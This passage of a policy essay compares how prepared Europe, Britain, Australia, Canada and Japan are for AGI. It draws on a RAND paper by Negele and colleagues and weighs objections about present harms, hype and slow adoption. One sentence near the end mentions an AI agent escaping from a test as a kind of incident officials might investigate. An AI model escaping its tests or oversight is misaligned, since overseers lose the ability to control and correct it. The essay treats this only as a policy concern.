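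Staff numbers and budgets are an imperfect measure of what officials understand, and the AI Office has gained the legal right to examine models since the study came out. Britain's 300 staff also depend on American goodwill, and the White House reportedly delayed their access to new models in September 2026. But the basic finding seems right, because a government that can't examine a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

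Europe did worse on its competitive position. Its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. It had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75 per cent for the United States, although the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers. EU start-ups received 6 per cent of the venture capital invested in AI in the first half of 2024, and industrial electricity cost more than twice as much as in the United States.

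Negele and colleagues give two reasons why a lag of under a year matters, even though it would seem to give Europe its own AGI soon after the first one. First, buyers strongly prefer the best model. OpenAI was earning $10 billion a year by mid-2025, while Mistral expected $60 million. Second, once AI does much of AI research, the leader may pull further ahead. The second reason is more important, but it depends on how far AI can speed up research, which they describe as unclear.

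Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked exports of these machines to China. Europe would find it much harder to use them as leverage against the United States, because ASML relies on American technology and Europe relies on American military protection.

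On the third test, the paper found EU plans increasingly ambitious but scattered across departments and governments. Only about €7 billion of the €200 billion that the EU hoped to mobilise for AI was new public money. Decisions on tax and the EU budget need every member state's agreement, so any one government can hold them up. The paper also compared the 500,000 chips then planned for the gigafactories with the more than one million that OpenAI expected to have by the end of 2025. Under the minimum sizes in the July 2026 call, all seven sites together could open with the equivalent of only 220,000 H100s.

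### From "plausible" to a plan

The authors want the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". Their model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Somebody of similar standing would lead a small expert team, finish within about six months and present the results to EU leaders. The team would answer three questions:

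- How can Europe benefit economically from AGI without becoming dependent on others?
- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it help keep the world stable?

The argument is that AGI may come soon, that it would matter enormously, and that Europe isn't ready. Negele and colleagues qualify the second claim, writing that neither explosive growth nor an overturned military balance is inevitable, and that weapons which suddenly decide wars have been rare. The argument also lacks evidence that a plan would make Europe readier. The EU's response to Draghi's report is not encouraging, since a year after its publication the EU had fully carried out 43 of his 383 recommendations, or 11 per cent.

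They answer that mistakes would be expensive, that AGI would affect many policies at once, and that technical details could change the right response. These are good reasons to study the problem, and to spend very little at first, before spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres. If a team the size of Draghi's, which had 11 people, cost €300,000 per person per year, six months of work would cost about €1.7 million. Even three times that would be less than a thousandth of what the EU plans to spend on gigafactories.

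### Australia, Canada and Japan

*Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026), published by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, summarises a roundtable held at Australia's Parliament House on 14 May 2026. The ministers Richard Marles (defence), Tim Ayres (industry) and Andrew Charlton (technology) attended. Because it is a summary of a discussion, it is much less of an assessment than RAND's. It doesn't mention AGI, although the foundation's head of existential threats took part in the discussion.

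The participants discussed seven priorities. Four were meant to build public trust: holding platforms responsible for harm, privacy reform, a stronger AI Safety Institute, and clear rules on training models with creative work. The other three were a data-centre strategy, testing models before use, and leadership on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific. They thought the safety institute needed more resources and some ability to enforce its findings, but it had neither when it opened a few weeks later.

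The Minderoo Foundation's central idea was that "leverage creates agency", meaning that if Australia hosts data centres, it can set terms for the companies that use them. But the foundation warned that Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were competing for the same investment. A company that dislikes Australia's terms can build in one of those countries, so Australia's leverage is strongest before the competition intensifies and over companies that particularly want Australian land and energy.

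RAND's tests can be applied roughly to the three governments outside Europe.

| | Awareness | Leverage | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Small institute; early access to one leading model through a cyber agency | Leading researchers, electricity, Cohere | Adoption targets; AGI not mentioned |
| Australia | Small institute that studies agents and oversight | Land and energy for data centres | Law on frontier AI proposed, no bill yet |
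| Japan | Institute known mainly for guides for companies | Chip-making materials and machines | Yearly revision, no binding duties |

Japan probably has the most leverage. Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print chips, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it in making the most advanced chips. Like the Netherlands, though, Japan depends on the United States for defence.

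None of these countries could bargain with the United States as an equal, so some researchers want them to act together. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India on shared computing, joint research and common negotiating positions. Such coordination is possible, since Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of chip-making machines to China at about the same time. But they did so at the United States' request, which is little evidence that they could stay united against it.

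### The case against planning for AGI

Governments have a limited number of officials who understand AI, and systems much simpler than AGI are already harming people. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude automated calculation, not advanced AI, to wrongly demand more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 welfare recipients. A legal check on the formula and someone with the authority to stop it would have helped. An official who spends the year on superintelligence isn't available to find the next Robodebt, which is certain to have victims, whereas AGI may not.

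Planning for AGI can also serve the companies that predict it. If a minister believes that AGI is close, chip subsidies look urgent and rules that might slow a national champion look reckless. The scientists who objected to von der Leyen's remark were worried about this influence. The RAND proposal by Negele and colleagues is open to the same complaint. It calls for a preparedness team that would include specialists who currently work at frontier companies and would consider investments of several hundred billion euros, much of which would go to American chip makers.

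The third objection is that technology spreads slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an invention changes the economy only after people have built products from it, learned to trust them and reorganised their work. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. If they are right, the first AGI would not cause an immediate emergency, and governments would have years to watch its effects and respond. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited by Negele and colleagues, similarly forecasts that AI will add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years.

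Experts are divided on how far the comparison with electricity holds. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be like that of electricity, the most likely single outcome. It gave a combined 35 per cent chance to larger impacts, on the scale of agriculture or beyond.

### Preparing without a confident forecast

Slow adoption is a good reason to wait before redesigning the tax system or retraining millions of workers, but it doesn't justify delaying security measures, because hackers can use AI without the reorganisation a factory would need. AI that speeds up AI research could also have large effects inside a single company before most firms had bought it. A government could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and still want to test new models for dangerous abilities.

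Testing is also a sensible response to hype. If the companies are exaggerating, skilled public evaluators are well placed to find out, which would keep ministers from spending money on exaggerated claims. The risk of regulatory capture is much greater with subsidies, which the companies want, than with inspections and incident reports. A preparedness team could take evidence from the laboratories without letting their staff help write the recommendations.

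The objection about present harms is harder to answer, because ministers have limited time even when they have enough money. Some measures would help with both present harms and more advanced AI. For example, officials with the power to demand a company's records after an accident could use it to investigate a faulty benefits system or an AI agent that escaped from a test. Other measures, such as planning for a superintelligence, would do nothing for someone wrongly told they owe money, so these deserve a small team rather than most of a department's attention.

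Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows. That is true of expertise and emergency plans, but not of a €100 billion data centre that turns out not to be needed. They also ask whether certain events, such as AI becoming able to work alone on month-long tasks or evidence of widespread disruption to jobs, should trigger faster decision-making in Europe. Governments could use similar triggers for expensive measures, agreeing now on what to do but spending the money only if a trigger is met.

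Some measures take longer than the warning might last. New data centres in Europe wait about 48 months for approval on average. If AI became able to do month-long tasks in mid-2028 and a government applied for permits only then, it would get them in mid-2032. The government could avoid most of this delay by approving sites and grid connections in advance, which is fairly cheap. It could buy the chips later, since they make up much of the cost and lose their value within a few years.
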